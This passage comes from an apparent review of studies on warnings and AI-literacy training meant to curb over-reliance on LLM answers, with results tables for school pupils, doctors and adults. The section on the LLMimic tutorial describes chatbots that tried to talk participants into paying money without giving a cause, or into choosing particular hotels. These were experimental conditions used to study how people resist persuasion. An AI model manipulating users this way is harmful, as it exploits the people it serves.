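The review separates reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a warning fails, it is therefore usually unclear at which step. Readers may not have become sceptical, may have become sceptical without checking, or may have checked without finding the error.

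Organisations may have reasons to display warnings even if readers ignore them, such as reducing their legal liability. Blanchard and colleagues note that warnings seem to offer limited protection. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

### Warnings about particular errors

A warning can be more effective if it describes where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on an AI more appropriately in three areas. For research summaries, such a warning might be that the tool often cites relevant pages that don't support its claims, or that it invents recent references more often than old ones. Readers would then know what to check first. However, the warning would have to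 change whenever a model update changed the pattern of errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an even more specific warning in a trial of 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three LLMs from different model families.

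Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the cues provided a benefit beyond that of training alone. The traffic light probably had a larger effect than the benchmark figure, because only the traffic light differed between cases, but the trial tested them only together.

A similar traffic light might work less well on ordinary errors. The researchers had planted the study's errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make them too. If several models have learned the same misconception, they may all give a wrong claim a green light.

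### A four-minute text

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and where they fail, and being able to use them well. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes the shortest attempt to teach it. In the study, 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

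Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen pupils read a text that explained how ChatGPT produces answers, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. They spent about four minutes reading. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

| Group | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
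| Training text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text made them significantly more likely to reject correct suggestions, but had no significant effect on how often they adopted wrong ones. At best, it led pupils to discount all suggestions equally, whether correct or wrong. If pupils responded the same way to a summary with 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, those who had read the text would accept about 16 fewer correct claims and avoid less than one additional error.

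The study is too small to show that the text didn't help with wrong suggestions. The text's true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru argue that a general aversion to ChatGPT doesn't explain their results, because such an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and with so few pupils, the true fall could be as large as the one for right suggestions.

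The design may also have made the text look worse than it was. Pupils had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's suggestion before they could enter their own answer. If they declined, they chose from four options that did not include it. When ChatGPT was right, a pupil who wanted to solve the puzzle independently therefore had no way to give the correct answer and was counted as under-relying. If the text encouraged pupils to think for themselves, it would have increased their measured under-reliance.

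Rejecting a wrong suggestion often didn't help either. Pupils did so 69 times, but then found the correct answer only 22 times.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts worked. In Morrill and Noetel's experiment, a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Chiang and Yin's, people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. The second text described a particular weakness, much like the warnings Blanchard and colleagues consider promising. A short text can therefore help in some settings, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that it will.

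### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a longer course with more practice, a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes, and discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they read a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt if necessary.

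Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with help from a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained all the necessary details, and the rest usually led to a vague or incomplete answer. The final comparison included 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't.

| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a detailed prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
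| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups rightly judged answers to detailed prompts more favourably than answers to incomplete ones, but the workshop group distinguished between them more sharply, with an odds ratio about 2.5 times as large. This is the closest of the training results to selective discounting. The evidence that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from incomplete ones is weaker, because the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

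Clerc and colleagues couldn't randomly assign pupils to the workshop, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. The groups may therefore have differed in science ability or in their teachers. The researchers found no clear differences in attitudes to AI before the workshop, but they didn't test ability. They also treated pupils in the same class as independent in their analysis, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

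Another concern is that 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If less motivated pupils were more likely to be absent, those who remained would have done better even without a workshop.

Follow-up questions may also be a weaker sign of success than they seem. To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers didn't collect the chats, so they relied on pupils to report whether they had asked any follow-up questions. Pupils who had just been taught to ask them may have been more inclined to say they had. However, pupils in the workshop group who reported asking more follow-up questions also wrote better answers, which wasn't the case in the other group.

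The workshop may not have caused all of these improvements. It taught pupils to notice when an answer was incomplete or didn't fit the task, and didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. A pupil who had learned to ask for more detail might get a fuller research summary, but would still have to open the sources to see whether they supported it.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The longest training was in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 doctors from Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the results. The trial's registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, also required the training to include hands-on practice.

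Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% without planted errors and 73.3% with them. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time without planted errors and 76.1% with them.

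If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. That is a large loss, especially since only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors in this trial lost 14 points when given bad advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained doctors might have lost the same amount or more.

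The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the good advice helping rather than the bad advice doing harm. A doctor who recognised and ignored all three errors would still have had less help than a doctor with six good recommendations. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, meaning uncritical acceptance of automated advice, but their comparison can't separate that from the effect of having fewer good recommendations.

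### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a more playful tutorial, LLMimic, in which people act as a model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally pick which of two responses a scoring system would score higher. After each question, they see their score change and read a short explanation. Some exercises deal with persuasion, including one in which participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

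The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without giving a cause, or promoted particular hotels in a booking system. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would be. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 65%.

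Persuasion fell in all three situations, which could simply mean that people became more cautious about everything the chatbot suggested rather than better at discounting its errors. Refusing to give money to a chatbot that offers no reason is sensible, but refusing to donate to a real charity doesn't avoid a mistake.

Fan and colleagues see signs of a more selective reaction. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). These averages exclude everyone who refused, and each group had only about 46 people per situation even before those exclusions, so the pattern may be due to chance.

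Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both because the tutorial and the video each discussed AI's limitations. The video group was still easier to persuade than the tutorial group, so the tutorial doesn't seem to have worked by lowering trust. A survey that measured only trust before and after the training would have missed the difference in how easily the groups were persuaded.

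### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

People who know more about AI are worse at judging when it has helped them, according to research described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. The underlying paper is *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues.

In the first of two studies, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

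One possible reason is that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. Someone who pastes in a question and accepts the reply has done little that could reveal whether it is right. People who know a lot about AI may also expect to be good at using it and take a fluent answer as proof that they are.

The finding doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. The study didn't randomly assign participants to learn about AI, and people who rate their knowledge of AI highly may also tend to rate their test scores highly. Participants also judged how many problems they had solved, not whether each answer was right, so they may still have known which answers were most doubtful.

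People sometimes underestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final six-question test. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the four groups with it. One of the AI groups received feedback intended to improve people's awareness of their own thinking, but it didn't make their predictions significantly more accurate or make them better at telling which of their answers were right. Encouraging people to reflect may therefore not be enough if they never find out what they got wrong.

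### What the more successful training had in common

| Study | Training | What people practised | What the researchers tested | Time before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text | Nothing | Accepting right and wrong answers to puzzles | None |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Judging AI answers and improving prompts | Judging AI answers and improving prompts | Two days |
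| Fan and colleagues | Role-playing tutorial | Producing answers as an LLM, some of them persuasive | Resisting persuasion by an LLM | Almost none |

In the two more successful courses, people practised something close to what the researchers later tested. The four-minute text gave pupils general information, which they then had to apply to maths puzzles on their own. This suggests that training improves the skills people practise, and that knowing how LLMs work isn't enough to tell which answers are wrong.

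But the courses differed in too many other ways to be sure. The workshop was about 30 times as long as the text, and it also offered practice, discussion and a narrower task. The tests differed too, and asking a follow-up question is probably easier than finding a mistake in a convincing solution. The doctors' course included practice and was ten times as long as the workshop, but there were no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't tell whether the extra hours were worthwhile.

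Feedback may matter as much as practice. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants didn't learn to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants became much more selective when they received both feedback and payment. Pupils in the workshop got a form of feedback because they could see whether a prompt had produced what they needed. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, and beginners would probably need someone to tell them whether they had judged it correctly.

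The most promising training for readers of research summaries would therefore give them real summaries with known errors, have them compare claims with the cited passages, and then show them what they missed. None of these trials tested such a course. To find out which part matters, researchers could give one group a text about common citation errors, a second group practice without answers, and a third group the same practice with answers, all for the same length of time. They would then need to count how many supported and unsupported claims each group accepted.

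None of the trials used AI research summaries, and none followed people for months. The longest known gap between training and testing was two days, in the French school. A warning may lose its effect even faster than training does, since people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own reminder, which participants saw only four times. Someone who reads ten AI summaries a day, each with the same warning, would see it about 900 times in three months.
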